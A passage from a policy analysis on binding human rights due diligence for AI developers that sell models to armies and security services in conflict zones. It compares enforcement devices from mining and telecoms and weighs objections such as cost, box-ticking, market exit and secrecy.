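Extending existing supply chain laws would not close the gap either, because a developer could treat all the workers who label its training data well and still sell the finished model to a junta. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) analysed more than a dozen enacted and pending laws and found that some apply to AI companies, which are not yet complying. Johnston wants lawmakers to cover AI supply chains more clearly, but he is concerned with harm done before release, such as low pay for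 data labellers.

None of these proposals would require a developer to complete a conflict analysis before releasing a general-purpose model. The Myanmar proposal comes closest, but its audits apply to social media platforms.

### Enforcement devices from older industries

Mining, oil and telecoms offer several ways to enforce such a duty. The OECD has published an AI version of the first one below, and the others are inferences from how those industries worked.

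| Device | In older industries | Possible counterpart in AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at a narrow point | Smelter audits | Checks on developers of foundation models | OECD guidance |
| Checks at a narrow point | Smelter audits | Conditions set by cloud hosts and model distributors | Inference |
| Independent assessors | Global Network Initiative reviews | Assessors with access to contracts and the dates of decisions | Inference |
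| Licence conditions | Operating licences for phone networks | Export licences that require a conflict analysis | Inference |
| Liability with a defence | Damages claims under France's vigilance law | Damages unless the developer proves it took proper care | Inference |

The OECD uses the term "control points" for the few companies that deal with many others and that are, or soon will be, subject to regulation and audits. Its examples in AI include chip makers, very large online platforms and developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A bank that uses a model could therefore check the developer's due diligence instead of investigating everyone in the supply chain, much as a phone maker relies on audits of smelters.

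This would help the bank, but it does not settle who would check the developer. A few large cloud companies could do the checking, because many frontier models run on their servers. A cloud host could refuse to run a model for a ministry of defence or interior until the developer had shown it a conflict analysis. It could also see some things a smelter's auditor never could, such as where the servers are and which customer is paying for them.

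The biggest cloud companies have conflicts of interest because they also sell their own AI and have military customers. A host might apply the check leniently to a developer that brings in a lot of revenue, or use it to hold back a competitor. The law would have to set the conditions and let an outside authority inspect the host.

Websites that distribute open models are a weaker control point. They could ask for a published assessment before listing a powerful model, which would influence a reputable company that wants the publicity. But anyone can upload the same files elsewhere within hours, so the check has to happen before the first upload, which in practice means the developer has to do it.

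The Global Network Initiative showed that companies will let outsiders examine sensitive decisions if the results stay largely confidential. But Telenor passed its assessment without a plan for leaving Myanmar, which shows the limits of this approach. Independent assessors of AI developers should test something more definite than good faith. For example, they could compare the date of the conflict analysis with the date the company approved the sale or release, to see whether anyone wrote the analysis afterwards to justify the decision. Outsiders currently have no way to find this out.

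The assessor should also read the warnings staff raised and check what managers did about them. A review of written procedures would have missed the lawyer's proposal that Ericsson's managers reportedly overruled. A public authority should appoint the assessor, because an assessor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

**Licence conditions.** Telecoms licences gave governments power over companies, and Myanmar's junta used that power to demand surveillance. An AI developer that serves a country from abroad usually has no such licence there, but its home government can require an export licence. That government could refuse a licence to supply a security service in a conflict zone unless the application included a conflict analysis.

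Making the due diligence analysis a condition of an export licence would be quick to enforce, since the sale cannot go ahead without the licence. The condition would not cover domestic sales, and hosted access may not legally count as an export. Officials could also approve a friendly government's application whatever the analysis contained, so the law should require them to explain their decision, at least to a parliamentary committee.

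A law could let victims claim damages from a developer when a customer used its model to abuse them, unless the developer proved that it had carried out proper due diligence. Similarly, under British bribery law, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

Victims would benefit because the company would have to prove its case from its own documents, which France's vigilance law does not require. They would still have to show that the customer used the developer's model, which may be impossible if only the army has the logs. A legislature could partly solve this by requiring developers to keep basic records of government sales and letting courts draw conclusions from missing records.

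The devices work better together. For example, a law could copy California's approach by requiring each large developer to publish its procedure for conflicts and follow it, but also set minimum requirements so that the procedure cannot be empty. These could be a conflict analysis before any sale to a security force, consultation with people from the country concerned, and a plan for withdrawing access. An appointed assessor would check the dates and files, and a developer that had followed the procedure properly could cite this in its defence in court.

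Developers that release open weights need an earlier deadline. They should finish their analysis and have it checked before publication, because a fine six months later cannot restore the safeguards. A small developer with a less capable model could reasonably do much less, in line with the OECD's principle that effort should match the company's size and the severity of the harm.

### The case against a binding duty

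Conflict analyses are expensive because they take specialists and time, and a global developer might need dozens of these analyses. The OECD responds, as do Abelson and Bijelic, that responsible companies win trust and therefore a competitive edge. This argument is not very convincing after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over two limits and OpenAI won one on broader terms.

Heightened due diligence costs little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Delay matters more, because a developer that waits two months for an analysis may lose its lead. The developer can avoid most of the delay by keeping analyses of the riskiest countries up to date, as Easterday's toolkit for technology companies suggests, so that only questions about the new model are left when it is ready. Some delay before publishing weights is unavoidable and is part of the rule's purpose.

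If due diligence is a legal defence, it could give companies cover for bad decisions, because their lawyers will look for the minimum that qualifies. A developer might hire a friendly consultant, file a long report and then sell the model to a junta with less legal risk than before. The history of compliance paperwork in other industries shows that this danger is real.

Lawmakers can discourage box-ticking by making courts judge what a developer did with its findings. If a developer identified a serious risk and deployed the model without reducing it, its report should weaken its defence. The law should never treat a certificate or a completed form as enough by itself. The OECD warns that companies should not rely on its guidance as a "blueprint for compliance" with legal requirements, and courts should be wary of a developer whose only defence is that it followed the guidance.

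Developers facing penalties for harm in conflict zones might stop serving the poor countries where those conflicts occur. The boycott of Congolese minerals, which followed a law that required only disclosure, is a strong reason to take this risk seriously.

The duty should therefore apply when a developer leaves a market as well as when it sells there. Before cutting off a country, a developer would have to assess who depends on the service and whether it could restrict access only for security forces. The OECD already prefers continuing a relationship if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. Applying the strictest rules to sales to armies, police and intelligence agencies, and lighter ones to ordinary public access, would also help. Even so, some developers would probably leave small markets, since no law can easily force a company to offer a service.

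A developer's own government may want a use of its model that the developer should refuse under its due diligence. The OECD tells companies to obey domestic law first and, where that law conflicts with the OECD's guidelines, to follow the guidelines as far as the law allows. This rule does not neatly cover a government's demand for "all lawful uses", because the law does not oblige a supplier to agree to that demand. The OECD's guidance would let the developer refuse but would not protect it afterwards.

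A legislature could, for example, forbid government agencies to penalise a supplier for asking how they use its product or for declining a particular use, while leaving them free to buy elsewhere. The United States Congress might be reluctant to limit the executive in this way during a war, but without some such protection, American developers under a binding duty would risk being penalised by their largest potential customer for doing what their regulator required.

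Secrecy is a more reasonable objection, because an army cannot publish its targeting methods, but it does not justify exempting all military sales from scrutiny. Inspectors with security clearance could read the developer's analysis and the contract, and publish only whether the company had met its duty. Privacy International wants states to stop using defence and national security as a blanket reason to avoid regulation, and to accept independent oversight instead. Such oversight would be difficult for operations under way, but much easier for purchasing decisions, which armies make months or years before they use the product.

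If American and European developers refuse a customer, the customer may turn to a rival outside the rule, such as a Chinese company, or download an open model, much as Congo's minerals went to Chinese buyers during the boycott.

A jurisdiction with a large market can extend the duty to some foreign companies. The EU can apply it to every developer that sells there, wherever it is based, as its due diligence directive will for very large companies. This would not reach a developer with no European business, or the weights of a model that is already public. The duty would therefore protect people mainly against the newest models, for the months before other developers catch up, and against the customised help that a supplier gives an army after the sale. An army that downloads a model for free usually still has to find engineers to connect it to a targeting system and keep it running.
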